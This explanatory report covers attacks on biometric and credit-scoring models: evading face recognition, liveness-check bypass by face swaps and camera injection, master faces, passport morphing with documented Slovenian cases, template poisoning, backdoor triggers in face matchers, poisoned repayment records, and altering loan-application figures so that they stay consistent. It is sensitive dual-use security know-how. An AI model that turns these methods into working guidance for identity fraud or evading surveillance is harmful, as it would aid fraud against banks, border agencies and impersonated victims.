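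Each additional camera gives the system another chance to recognise the person. If the outcomes are independent, a 60% evasion rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, over three sightings. But a 60% rate could also mean that the disguise always works for 60 people in 100 and never for the other 40. In that case, the rate stays at 60% however many cameras there are.

The truth should lie somewhere in between, and the street test gives a rough idea where. In the National Physical Laboratory's results, recognition rates over ten walks varied from person to person nearly twice as much as they would if each walk were an independent chance. The system had persistent trouble recognising some people. If the failures caused by a disguise clustered as much, a 60% evasion rate would fall to about a third over three sightings. This estimate extrapolates from undisguised people and a single algorithm,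 and a disguise that exploits a particular model might well fail or succeed more consistently.

Extra cameras that run the same recognition model add less protection than you would expect from their number, and a camera with a different model adds more. In one experiment, a person whose face paint defeated FaceNet about half the time would still have had a more than 90% chance of being recognised by each of the five strongest models tested.

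### Why false alarms help the evader

Because wanted people are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one million travellers pass through an airport and ten of them are on the watchlist. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% of the travellers who are not on the list and misses 1% of those who are, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms and about ten correct ones.

- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
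- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

About 99 out of every 100 alarms concern an innocent person, so officers who stop everyone flagged will soon want a higher match threshold.

The street test shows what this costs. The table applies its measured rates to the same million travellers, ten of them wanted.

| Match threshold | False alarms | Wanted people recognised, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 12,000 | 9.4 |
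| 50 | 5,200 | 9.2 |
| 55 | 1,700 | 8.9 |
| 60 | 500 | 8.7 |
| 63 | None in the test | 8.3 |

There are so many false alarms because the watchlist held 180,000 faces, far more than police normally use. With 18,000 faces there would be about a tenth as many. Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 seems a good trade-off, since it removes practically all the false alarms and loses one wanted person in ten.

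Those people weren't trying to hide, however. A disguise that took three points off every score would have the same effect as raising the threshold by three points. At a threshold of 60, it would increase the miss rate by 3.6 percentage points, from 13.3% to 16.9%, but at a threshold of 45 the increase would be only about 1.3 percentage points. As the threshold rises, more of the genuine scores sit just above it, where a modest disguise is enough to push them under. Real disguises don't lower every score equally, but a mediocre one still raises the miss rate most when the threshold is high.

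Fairness is also a reason for operators to set a higher threshold. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, false alarms at the lower thresholds fell disproportionately on black women. For a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight out of ten false alerts in the London police's 2025 figures involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, although the force called the sample very small.

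British police run their systems strictly. London's cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year and set off 12 false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. That is about one in 250,000, a rate 250 times lower than the 0.1% in the airport example. The force typically uses a threshold of 0.64 (on a different scale from the one in the table), and officers review each alert before acting. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that a trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 used the same threshold. The trial scanned roughly 7,500 faces and produced no false alerts, although its target rate of 0.1% would have allowed seven or eight.

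None of these operational figures includes a miss rate, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). There may have been no wanted people in the crowd, or the cameras may have missed several. An operator hears about every false alarm, often from the person it stopped, but successful evasions do not appear in the statistics. The obvious way to measure misses is to plant volunteers in the crowd, as in the street test, and some of them would have to try to avoid being recognised.

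## Can an impostor pass a live face check?

A wanted person only has to stop looking like themselves to a camera, but an impostor has to look like one particular victim. If e(v) is the embedding of the victim's stored photo and τ is again the match threshold, the impostor needs a perturbation δ for which

s(e(x + δ), e(v)) ≥ τ

Very few strangers' faces satisfy this by accident.

How much an impostor has to raise the match score depends on the threshold and on how alike the two people already look. An impostor whose own face scores 0.39 against the victim's photo, for example, has to gain 0.11 to reach a threshold of 0.50, or 0.26 to reach 0.65. Someone who starts at 0.10 has to gain 0.40 or 0.55. A fraudster with many stolen identities can therefore save effort by picking one that belongs to a lookalike.

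The US Department of Homeland Security measured how much resemblance helps an impostor. It tested 16 commercial products that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document, using 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. When impostor and victim were demographically similar, the median product's false match rate was 11 times as high, and only seven of the 16 products kept it to an acceptable level, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. One vendor, Shufti, says its product made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. These comparisons apparently involved no disguise, so they measure the effect of resemblance alone.

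Most impostors can more easily show the system a picture of the victim than change their own face. The matcher offers little protection against this, because it is supposed to accept the victim's face. The system has to detect that the face does not belong to a live person in front of the camera.

### Where the false picture enters

| | Worn or shown to the camera | Real-time face swap | Injection attack |
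|---|---|---|---|
| Where the false signal enters | In front of the lens | In software that alters live video, which then goes to a screen or into the data stream | In the data stream, in place of the camera's output |
| Matcher | Easy with a good photo of the victim, hard with a pattern on one's own face | Easy | Easy if the footage shows the victim |
| Liveness check | The main obstacle, since it looks for paper, screens and masks | Has to miss the flaws in the swap | Finds no paper or screen, but prepared footage can't answer random prompts |
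| Device integrity | Nothing to defeat | An obstacle only if the impostor injects the swap | The main obstacle |

In a presentation attack, the impostor wears something or holds it up to the camera. The skill needed varies widely. According to the review by Maple and colleagues, using a printed photo takes almost no skill. A video on a tablet is slightly more sophisticated, showing blinking and changes of expression. Make-up can produce a very accurate likeness but requires a skilled artist. Wax and 3D-printed masks look realistic but are poor at fooling liveness checks, whereas a silicone mask can move at the eyes and mouth.

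An impostor could also use an adversarial pattern on their own face. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an attack that projects a calculated pattern of light onto a live face, and rates it as highly transferable to commercial services. The face paint experiment gives some reason for doubt, because its pattern lost most of its effect between the simulation and real skin, and it only had to achieve evasion, not impersonation.

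Someone who edits a digital picture has more freedom than someone who must appear before a live camera. *Flux-Guard* (2026) altered portraits to match a chosen other person, with the aim of protecting privacy, and obtained consistently high average similarity scores from two commercial services. These averages do not show how many pictures crossed a match threshold. An impostor who can submit a digital picture to a bank also has little reason to alter their own portrait, because they could submit a picture of the victim instead.

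An impostor can try to pass a live face check with a real-time face swap, which combines the identity features from a photo of the victim with the pose, expression and lighting from live video of the impostor. *FaceSwapGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two swapping methods to make 1,000 pictures each and submitted them to three commercial matchers, which accepted between 91.6% and 99.9% of them as the victim. These were still pictures of celebrities, and the test didn't include a liveness check. The paper's proposed defence is to add an invisible perturbation to people's photos before they post them online, so that swaps made from those photos no longer match, but this doesn't protect the photo on a stolen passport.

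Impostors often combine face swaps with injection, using the swap to make the false picture and injection to deliver it. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) distinguishes injected footage that the impostor prepared in advance from live footage in which a program has swapped the face. In both cases the verification software processes the video as if it came from an ordinary camera.

Remote onboarding systems accept an applicant only if the matcher and the liveness check both say yes, as *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) sets out. If M, L and D stand for passing the matcher, the liveness check and a check on the device, then

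P(accepted) = P(M) × P(L given M) × P(D given M and L)

Suppose an injected face swap has a 95% chance of passing the face match, a 20% chance of passing the device check and a 30% chance of passing a third check. With these invented figures, it passes all three 5.7% of the time. A perfect face match would raise that only to 6%, whereas removing the device check would raise it to 28.5%.

### How a liveness check works

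A passive liveness check requires no action from the user. NIST (2023) tested passive checks that used only software and ordinary two-dimensional images. Such software may look for the texture of real skin, small movements and blinking, or for signs that the camera is filming a copy, such as the wavy interference pattern of a screen. Other passive detectors look for flaws in a synthetic face, such as a visible seam where it was blended into the head. The software turns these clues into a score and compares it with a threshold, so a stricter threshold again rejects more honest users.

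A challenge-response check, also called an active check, asks the user to do something they can't predict. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) built one at Brno University of Technology and describe it in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. The user holds still for two seconds, then performs a random series of actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye, each within a time limit. Software tracks points on the face and hands to confirm each action. Some products instead flash random colours on the phone's screen and check that the face reflects them in the right order.

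Asking the user to make a random movement, such as turning their head left, can expose a recorded video, but the correct movement is weak evidence against a live face swap, which copies the impostor's own movements onto the victim's face. Newer designs ask for actions that are difficult to redraw in real time, such as turning the head sharply or putting a hand across the face, while a passive detector checks the video for mistakes.

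A check that looks for screens and paper reveals little about injected video, which may never have been displayed on a screen or printed and so may have no interference pattern or paper texture to detect. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about identity documents, where injection bypasses every test that assumes a physical object in front of a real sensor. A good result in a presentation attack test therefore can't show that a product resists injection. Firc and colleagues note that the international standard for such tests doesn't cover virtual cameras. Europe has a separate specification for injection, and its identity-proofing standard now requires independent tests against it, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026).

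An app can check for injection partly by inspecting the device. It can look for a virtual camera, a program that imitates a phone, or signs that the owner has removed the phone's built-in protections. It can also read the motion sensors. A phone in someone's hand moves slightly during a selfie, but the sensor readings may be missing or show too little movement if the picture comes from somewhere else.

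### How often do impostors get through?

Commercial liveness checks did badly when researchers first injected deepfakes into them. *Seeing is Living?* (2022) reports effective attacks on every API it evaluated from the global market, with a 90% success rate on one of them. Checks that required users to perform an action were only slightly safer than those that did not.

The most recent results are mixed. Firc and colleagues ran 108 live sessions with six volunteers, 36 of them genuine and 72 with an injected real-time face swap. The swaps used two freely available programs and 24 borrowed identities. They measured the passive detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Prompting people to make gestures helped, raising the AUC from 0.878 when they held still to an average of 0.988 across the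 gestures.

Some prompts helped more than others. Asking for a change of expression did not clearly improve detection, and one program's swaps were harder to detect when part of the face was covered than when the person held still. That program had a feature for handling objects in front of the face, which may explain the result, but the researchers did not repeat the test with the feature off. Attackers took longer to satisfy the prompts, typically 3.6 or 4.0 seconds compared with 3.1 for genuine users. The delay is a useful clue, but a slow phone or connection could also cause one.

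The complete Brno system accepted two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. These results are encouraging, but the sample was only six people, and the volunteers did not adjust their attacks to beat the system. The researchers also discarded sessions that ran out of time, so the figures exclude an unknown number of failures.

Services already in use did much worse in Milan, where Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) tested ten commercial selfie checks that estimate the age of visitors to adult websites (*X-rated Compliance Theater*). A picture or video on a second screen got past five of the ten. Injection got past nine with a simulated phone on a laptop and seven with a modified real phone. Real-time deepfakes got past eight by at least one of these routes, and ordinary social media filters got past nine. Several services asked users to change their expression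 or turn their head, but some always used the same prompts, and one did not seem to check whether the face still looked right as it turned.

These figures count services, not attempts, and a service counted as beaten if any type of picture worked within three tries. The impostor only had to look like an adult, not match a particular person's face, and a website has less to lose from a mistake than a bank does. Two providers that compare a selfie with an identity document detected the injected video at that step, although both had missed injection elsewhere in their services. Providers may well keep their stricter checks for customers who need them, and a bank can't tell from the provider's name which version it is getting.

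The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swap programs and eight camera-injection programs discussed on darknet forums and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five of the 17 could swap faces in real time, and three of those could feed the result into a live check. These counts come from the programs' documentation, not from tests. Most of the injection programs struggled to keep in time with the check's prompts. They sometimes got past checks that ran in a web browser but generally failed against modern verification software with built-in integrity checks. The weakness of browser checks may partly explain the high success rates in Milan, where visitors reached the checks through websites.

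The World Economic Forum also repeats claims by iProov that injection attacks rose 783% in 2024 and by Jumio that they rose 88% in 2025. Both companies sell protection against these attacks, and a percentage increase means little without the number it started from. In Persona's data, most fraudulent selfies were still presentation attacks.

Only four of the 18 liveness checks in the Department of Homeland Security's test kept the share of missed presentation attacks within the test's limit, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

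None of this applies directly to an airport. According to *Face Deepfakes* (2025), it is difficult for a deepfake to fool a physical system such as border control. The agency owns the camera, so a traveller can't easily replace its output, and an officer may notice someone holding up a tablet. A traveller has more to gain from tampering with the passport photo beforehand, for example with a morph.

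### Can one face match many people?

The attacks so far mostly rely on a picture of the victim. A master face is meant to work without one, because it matches many enrolled people at once. The attacker looks for a face m that does the following:

maximise over m: the number of people i for whom s(e(m), e(i)) ≥ τ

*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) reported that a single artificial "master face" could match more than 20% of the people in a well-known photo collection. A set of nine matched 43.82% of the collection's 5,749 people, according to *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023). That paper also showed that nine pictures that people would find almost identical could match different groups of people. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) found that its master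 faces generally kept working in simulated presentation attacks.

Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested the published master faces on six newer face recognition models. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as a stranger's face would. The original work had reported 17% to 22% at the same setting, even for people not used in designing the faces. But it used older models and tuned each face to the model under attack.

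Terhörst and colleagues also argued that master faces should get weaker as models improve. Even if a model separates everyone perfectly, a master face can sit between several people who do not match one another and match them all. At one threshold, the best possible master face would match 12.5% of people if embeddings had two numbers, but only 7.5% if they had three. As embeddings get longer, the number of people the model can tell apart grows exponentially, while the number that one face can match grows much more slowly. The researchers extrapolated this from embeddings of three to ten numbers. Real models do not separate people perfectly, so an attacker still has some chance of success.

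Paik and colleagues exploited that room, and their results also show how much access to the target's commercial service helped the attacker. The table gives the share of people in each of two photo collections whom an attacker could impersonate within 30 tries on that service, at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

| Faces submitted | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Random strangers | 0.29% | 0.33% |
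| Master faces designed on another model | 0.47% | 0.57% |
| Master faces designed with access to the service | 0.82% | 1.04% |

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Terhörst and colleagues found that master faces transfer poorly, but such faces can still beat chance on a modern matcher if the attacker can study it. Even then, the attack fails on about 99 in 100 accounts.

An attacker has better odds if matching any enrolled person is enough. An office door might open for any of 500 employees, with a false match rate of one in 100,000 per comparison. At the rates Paik and colleagues measured, an attacker would get in about 3% to 4% of the time with five random faces, and about 7% or 21% with five master faces, depending on the photo collection. These estimates assume that the employees' chances of being matched are independent. The 7% figure rests on one or two matched photos among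 10,572, so the size of the master faces' advantage is very uncertain. The experiments used digital pictures rather than pictures shown to a camera.

The idea came from "MasterPrints", artificial fingerprints that each match many people. They work because the small sensor on a phone reads only part of a finger, and parts of different fingers are more alike than whole ones. Terhörst and colleagues point out that a face system normally captures the whole face and so does not have this weakness. Voice recognition can also compare people through embeddings, and Paik and colleagues expect their method to extend to voices, fingerprints and irises, but they have not tested it. Imitating one particular speaker is a separate problem. None of the 17 face-swap programs in the World Economic Forum's review included voice cloning, so an impostor who has to speak in the victim's voice would need another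 program and would have to sync the sound with the lips.

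## Can the stored photo or the model be tampered with beforehand?

Many passport offices accept photos that applicants bring or upload, so a traveller may have influenced the photo that a border gate compares with their live face. In a morphing attack, a wanted person finds an accomplice who has a clean record and a similar face. They blend their two photos into a morph, and the accomplice applies for a passport with it. Because the morph looks like the accomplice, the office issues the passport, and the wanted person travels on it. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, call such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document.

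The gate works normally throughout. The passport's security features are in order because a government issued it, and a check of the name returns the accomplice's clean record. The matcher then compares the traveller with a photo that blends the traveller's face with the accomplice's, and it finds a strong resemblance. Whether two pictures show the same person has no right answer when one of them shows two people. Passport rules assume one passport per person, as Busch (2025) points out in *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems*. A separate search of the live face against a watchlist could still recognise the traveller, since the morph changes only the stored photo.

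### Why one photo can match two people

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two embeddings. Suppose two people's embeddings lie 80 degrees apart and the match threshold is 0.4.

- Between the two people: cos 80° = 0.17, no match
- Between the exact midpoint and either person: cos 40° = 0.77, a match

For embeddings z₁ and z₂ of length one, *Worst-Case Morphs* (2021) gives the midpoint as

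z* = (z₁ + z₂) / ‖z₁ + z₂‖

A threshold of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees, so an exact midpoint would match both members of any pair up to 132 degrees apart. This threshold would allow pairs who hardly look alike, but in practice the two people need to resemble each other because a clerk and perhaps a border officer will look at the photo. A blend of a man and a woman, for example, would probably make an alert official suspicious.

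A blended image only approximates the midpoint. According to *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024), the ideal embedding is easy to calculate but hard to turn back into a picture of a face. However, an inexact blend can still match both people. If it misses the midpoint by an angle φ in a direction that favours neither person, its similarity to each is cos 40° × cos φ, which stays above 0.4 until φ reaches about 58 degrees. If it misses directly towards one person, its similarity to the other falls below 0.4 after about 26 degrees.

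### Why better matchers can accept more morphs

More accurate matchers tend to be more vulnerable to morphs, which Busch calls the "morphing attack paradox". The same geometry helps explain this. The live picture taken at the gate never has quite the same embedding as the traveller's photo used in the morph. If q is the similarity between those two pictures, and their differences are unrelated to the accomplice, the live picture scores about q × 0.77 against an ideal morph.

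| Two photos of the same person score (q) | Live picture against the ideal morph | At a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.38 | Rejected |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | Accepted |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | Accepted |

A good matcher is trained to ignore changes in age, lighting and hairstyle, so q is high. This helps both the honest traveller with a nine-year-old photo and the wanted person. A threshold above 0.77 would stop even the ideal morph, but it would also reject three of the five genuine pairs in the first section's invented example.

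For NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) made 40,799 morphs, each from photos of two people of the same sex and birthplace whose ages differed by at most a year. They compared the morphs with other photos of both people, using several matchers set to a false match rate of one in 1,000. Of these morphs, 52.4% fooled every matcher, so each matcher accepted at least that share.

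NIST's regular evaluation uses a stricter false match rate of one in 10,000, according to NIST's *FATE MORPH*. A morph counts as a success there only if both people match it. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, gave these results for four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Morphs that matched both people | Honest photos missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercore | 24% | Under 1% |
| Tinkoff | 11% | 2.4% |
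| A general-purpose algorithm | 39% | 1.2% |
| One designed to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The morph-resistant algorithm would turn away one honest traveller in nine, which no airport would accept. But Cybercore did better than the general-purpose algorithm on both measures, so the paradox is only a tendency.

In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST reported that the most accurate matchers were still highly susceptible to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Over seven years, the miss rates of five leading developers had fallen markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs had barely improved. One of the best dedicated morph detectors, which are separate from the matchers, would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photo in 100. Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna was a little more hopeful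 at the same workshop. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes her early results as showing some improvement in face recognition systems, although the attacks are evolving too. The two findings may not conflict, because Franco uses a different measure from NIST's, counting how many pictures of a person, and how many different systems, will match a given morph.

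People also often fail to spot morphs. In a study that David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented at the workshop, untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Telling them about morphs beforehand made only a small difference.

### Passports that two people could use

In September 2018, German activists obtained an authentic German passport with a photo that blended one of their members with Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, according to *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2022). The activists did this as a stunt, but a criminal trade soon followed.

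The best-documented cases come from Slovenia. Busch reports that police at Ljubljana airport detected more than 40 morphing cases in the twelve months to September 2021. Albanian citizens bought a Slovenian passport and a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry described the scheme at a 2022 conference, covered in Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). Several passengers on one flight had passed through automated gates before a Polish border guard caught one of them. They had each paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros and were seeking refugee status.

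In written answers that NIST (2022) published, Torkar added that the crime group started with its customers and then looked for a Slovenian citizen who resembled each one. Investigators confirmed that the photos were morphs and identified both the owners and the users of the passports. In two passports, the fingerprints on the chip matched those of the real owner, a Slovenian citizen, which helped investigators prosecute the owner.

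Nobody knows how common such passports are. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* says over 1,000 have been discovered in Europe but gives no breakdown. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports a survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries, in which about half had never found a morph and the others had found between one and five each, or about 50 in total at most. Since the Slovenian police alone had found more than 40, the survey either missed the worst-affected force or counted differently. The figure of 1,000 may be right, but the Slovenian cases are much firmer evidence.

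Ngan and Grother note that the known cases were discovered through traditional border and immigration work, so they exclude everyone who got through. Australia may have seen a variant in photos submitted through a visa app. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Prince describes pictures in which the travellers' faces seemed to sit inside another man's head, although his department could not confirm that they were morphs.

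The Slovenian customers were migrants, and none of these accounts mentions a terrorist. But the accounts show that the method works on real gates, and a wanted person with an accomplice could buy the same service. The weak point is the passport application, so the passport office can largely prevent this attack by taking the photo itself.

### Moving a stored face step by step

Some systems keep updating the face they have on file, unlike a passport, whose photo stays the same until it expires. A phone may add a new picture after an accepted login to keep up with changes such as a beard or ageing. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) cites Apple's Face ID as an example and shows how an attacker could exploit such updates, an attack known as template poisoning. The template is the set of stored pictures or embeddings. The attacker presents a series of disguised faces,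 each close enough to the stored ones to pass but a little closer to the attacker's own. Every accepted picture widens or shifts the range of faces that the system accepts, until it accepts the attacker without a disguise. The owner can still log in and so has little reason to suspect anything.

The speed of the attack depends on how the system compares faces. In a simplified example, faces lie along a line, with the owner's ten stored pictures at 0 and the attacker at 6, and the system accepts anything within a distance of 4. If it compares a new face with the nearest stored picture, the attacker needs to add only one disguised picture, at 4, because their own face is then 2 away from it. If it compares a new face with the average of the stored pictures, that picture moves the average only to 0.36. The attacker needs seven pictures, each at the edge of what the system accepts, to move the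 average past 2, where the system accepts their own face.

Lovisotto and colleagues saw the same difference when they tested the attack with 1,000 attacker-victim pairs and three face recognition models. The attacker knew the model and the update rule and had one photo of the victim. They counted an attack as successful if the system then accepted at least half of the attacker's undisguised photos.

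| New face compared with | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the stored faces | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Nearest stored face | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

When the attacker had to design the disguises on a different model, 5% to 30% of attacks succeeded after ten attempts, depending on the models and the comparison rule.

This is a laboratory result. The researchers drew the disguises, patterned glasses, onto stored photos, with no camera and no liveness check. They also set the thresholds where false matches and false non-matches were equally common, which let in between 0.9% and 3% of strangers. A bank or phone maker would set a far stricter threshold, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. The attacker also needs the victim's device in hand several times, and repeated failures can lock it, so template poisoning seems more of a risk from a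 spouse or a colleague than from a fraud ring. The attack can also be detected because its pictures push the stored face in one consistent direction, which legitimate changes seldom do. A check for this caught more than 99% of attacks by the second attempt, although it also flagged roughly 5% to 8% of legitimate updates.

### Hidden triggers in a matcher

An attacker who can reach a matcher's training data could tamper with every system that later uses the model. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an unusual pair of glasses, and adds photos of many different people wearing it, all labelled as one target person. Training then solves two problems at once:

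minimise over θ: Σ L(θ, x, y) + Σ L(θ, x + t, y*)

The first sum covers ordinary photos x with their correct names y. The second covers photos with the trigger t, all labelled as the target y*. The finished model recognises ordinary faces as well as before, but the trigger moves any wearer's embedding towards the target's. If the trigger photos had many different false labels instead of one, the trigger could move wearers' embeddings away from those of their own stored photos, which would help someone on a watchlist avoid a match.

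Such a hidden rule is called a backdoor. It lets an attacker choose the model's weakness instead of searching for an existing one, as someone making an adversarial input must. Accuracy tests are unlikely to find the backdoor because their photos don't contain the trigger, so the model could score very well even on millions of faces.

This attack is difficult because it requires control of the training process or the ability to edit the finished model. Lovisotto and colleagues left it out of their own experiment for that reason. An insider at a supplier might have that access, as might someone who publishes a doctored photo collection or a free model on which a supplier builds its product.

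Maple and colleagues rank attacks on the model among the most persistent threats to face recognition, but they base this on a review of research papers, so the ranking reflects what interests researchers more than what criminals do. Hidden triggers in face matchers have so far been found only in the laboratory, and there is no publicly documented case in a border or bank system.

### False repayment records in a credit model

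Lenders retrain their credit models on records of who repaid, and a fraud ring could supply some of those records. It might take out many small loans under identities that share an odd combination of details, and repay them all on time. Once the retrained model rates such applicants as safe, the ring could apply for large loans with the same combination and never repay them. An insider could also corrupt the records by entering repayments that never happened.

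The more common the pattern, the more false repayments the ring needs. If 20 past borrowers fit the pattern and six defaulted, the default rate is 30%, twice the 15% cut-off used in the first section. Adding k false repayments lowers the rate to 6 / (20 + k), which drops below 15% once k exceeds 20. If 2,000 past borrowers fit the pattern and 600 defaulted, the ring needs more than 2,000 false repayments, and the interest alone may cancel out the profit.

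Real models don't keep a separate default rate for every pattern. A simple formula such as logistic regression spreads the evidence over all its features, so 21 records among a million would barely change it. A flexible model that picks out rare combinations could change much more, unless its developers set it to ignore very small groups.

This attack also has no publicly documented criminal case, and it would be slow. The small loans have to reach the end of their terms before the lender retrains the model, which may take a year or more, and the ring can't tell whether the attack has worked until it applies for a large loan. Once the large loans default, they also enter the training data, and the next version of the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of risk.

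## Can altered application figures turn a refusal into a loan?

A fraudster without access to a lender's training data can still choose what to write on the application form. If a credit model would refuse the truthful application, the fraudster can look for other figures that form a valid record and get the model's approval. Tests on real credit data show that such figures often exist. It is much less clear how easily an outsider could find them, because most of the tests gave the attacker far more information than a loan applicant has.

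### Why image attacks produce impossible applications

The gradient methods in the first section slightly change every number in the input. This works on a photo because each pixel can take any value in its range, regardless of the pixels around it. In a loan record, the same changes break domain constraints, for example by lowering the debt ratio without changing debts or income.

Categorical fields are also hard to alter slightly. Models usually store a category as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the option that applies and a 0 for each of the others, so a homeowner is 1, 0, 0 when the options are owner, tenant and other. A gradient step might turn this into 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, which matches none of the options. Even a valid change of category can be too large to count as a perturbation. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of switching an applicant from employed to unemployed, which alters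 one field but changes the meaning of the whole application.

The applicant also controls only the mutable features. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) counts self-reported income as mutable, but not the age of an account.

Many credit models have no useful gradient because they consist of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income exceeds 30,000. A random forest combines the predictions of hundreds of trees, while XGBoost, a popular alternative, adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. An attacker therefore has to query the model repeatedly, or attack a substitute neural network and hope that the same changes to the application also work on the real model.

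*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) describes tests at Sony of three attacks designed for images on a model trained on 1,000 German loan applications. At first, all three failed every time because they were set up for a cut-off risk score of 0.5, while the model's cut-off for refusal was 0.192. Once the researchers corrected this, every attempt succeeded, but up to 87% of the values in the altered applications were impossible. They then restricted the attacks to valid values and left four fields unchanged, and every attempt still succeeded. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127.

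That perfect success rate is less alarming than it sounds. The model was crude, and more than half of the applications it rejected were good. The researchers also let the attacker edit 16 of the 20 fields, including the current account, which a bank can often look up.

### The smallest change that keeps the record valid

Let M be the set of mutable features and Ω (omega) the set of domain constraints. The attacker then has to solve this problem:

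minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = approve, δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside M, and x + δ obeys every rule in Ω

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) sort the rules into four kinds. A rule can forbid any change to a feature, set its upper and lower limits, restrict its type of value (such as whole numbers or a fixed list of categories), or require an arithmetic relationship between several features. Most earlier attacks ignored the arithmetic rules.

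Suppose a lender calculates the log-odds of default, the total z in the first section's formula, as

z = −1.5 + 3 × (debt ratio) − 0.02 × (income in thousands)

and refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 20%. An applicant earns 40,000 a year and spends 16,000 of it on debt, which gives a ratio of 0.40. The only domain constraint is that the ratio equals debt payments divided by income.

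| Application | Income | Debt ratio | Probability of default | Decision | Valid record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 40,000 | 0.40 | 25.0% | Refused | Yes |
| Both figures nudged separately | 43,000 | 0.32 | 19.8% | Approved | No, the ratio should be 0.37 |
| Only income changed | 48,000 | 0.40 | 22.1% | Refused | No, the ratio should be 0.33 |
| Income changed, ratio recalculated | 48,000 | 0.33 | 18.8% | Approved | Yes |

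An image attack tends to produce figures like those in the second row. These figures reverse the decision, but a single line of code at the lender would catch the contradiction.

In this example the domain constraint helps the applicant. Stating an income of 48,000 lowers the log-odds by 0.16 directly and by another 0.20 through the ratio, which the lender's own software may well recalculate. The applicant would have to claim an income of at least about 46,250 to get the loan, or about 54,300 if the ratio stayed at 0.40.

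People exaggerated their incomes long before lenders used machine learning. An adversarial calculation also shows them which figure to change and how small the change can be. Income is an option only if applicants can misstate it, so a lender can rule it out by checking it against payslips or bank records.

### A test on a bank's overdraft model

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test on a working credit system. It studied the model that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, used to decide on overdrafts. When a payment would take an account below zero, the model either approved the overdraft automatically or recommended refusal, which an employee could overrule. An attacker who turned a refusal into an approval would therefore also avoid the human check.

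The model was a random forest of 500 trees that classified about 80% of new requests correctly. It used 46 features, 16 of which could be altered. The other 30 included the kind of information the bank controls, such as its risk rating for the customer and totals from past transactions. The bank kept the actual features secret, so the published examples are stand-ins of similar complexity.

Ghamizi and colleagues first tried three existing attacks, but none of the altered requests was valid. They then adapted one of the attacks to the domain constraints, tried a random search for valid records, and finally designed an evolutionary search.

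| Method | Decision flipped | Decision flipped by a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Attack designed for decision trees | 74.9% | 0% |
| Projected gradient descent on a substitute network | 17.3% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack on a substitute network | 80.0% | 0% |
| Decision-tree attack adapted to the constraints | 25.9% | 0% |
| Random search for valid records | 57.2% | 0% |
| Evolutionary search | 27.1% | 17.2% |

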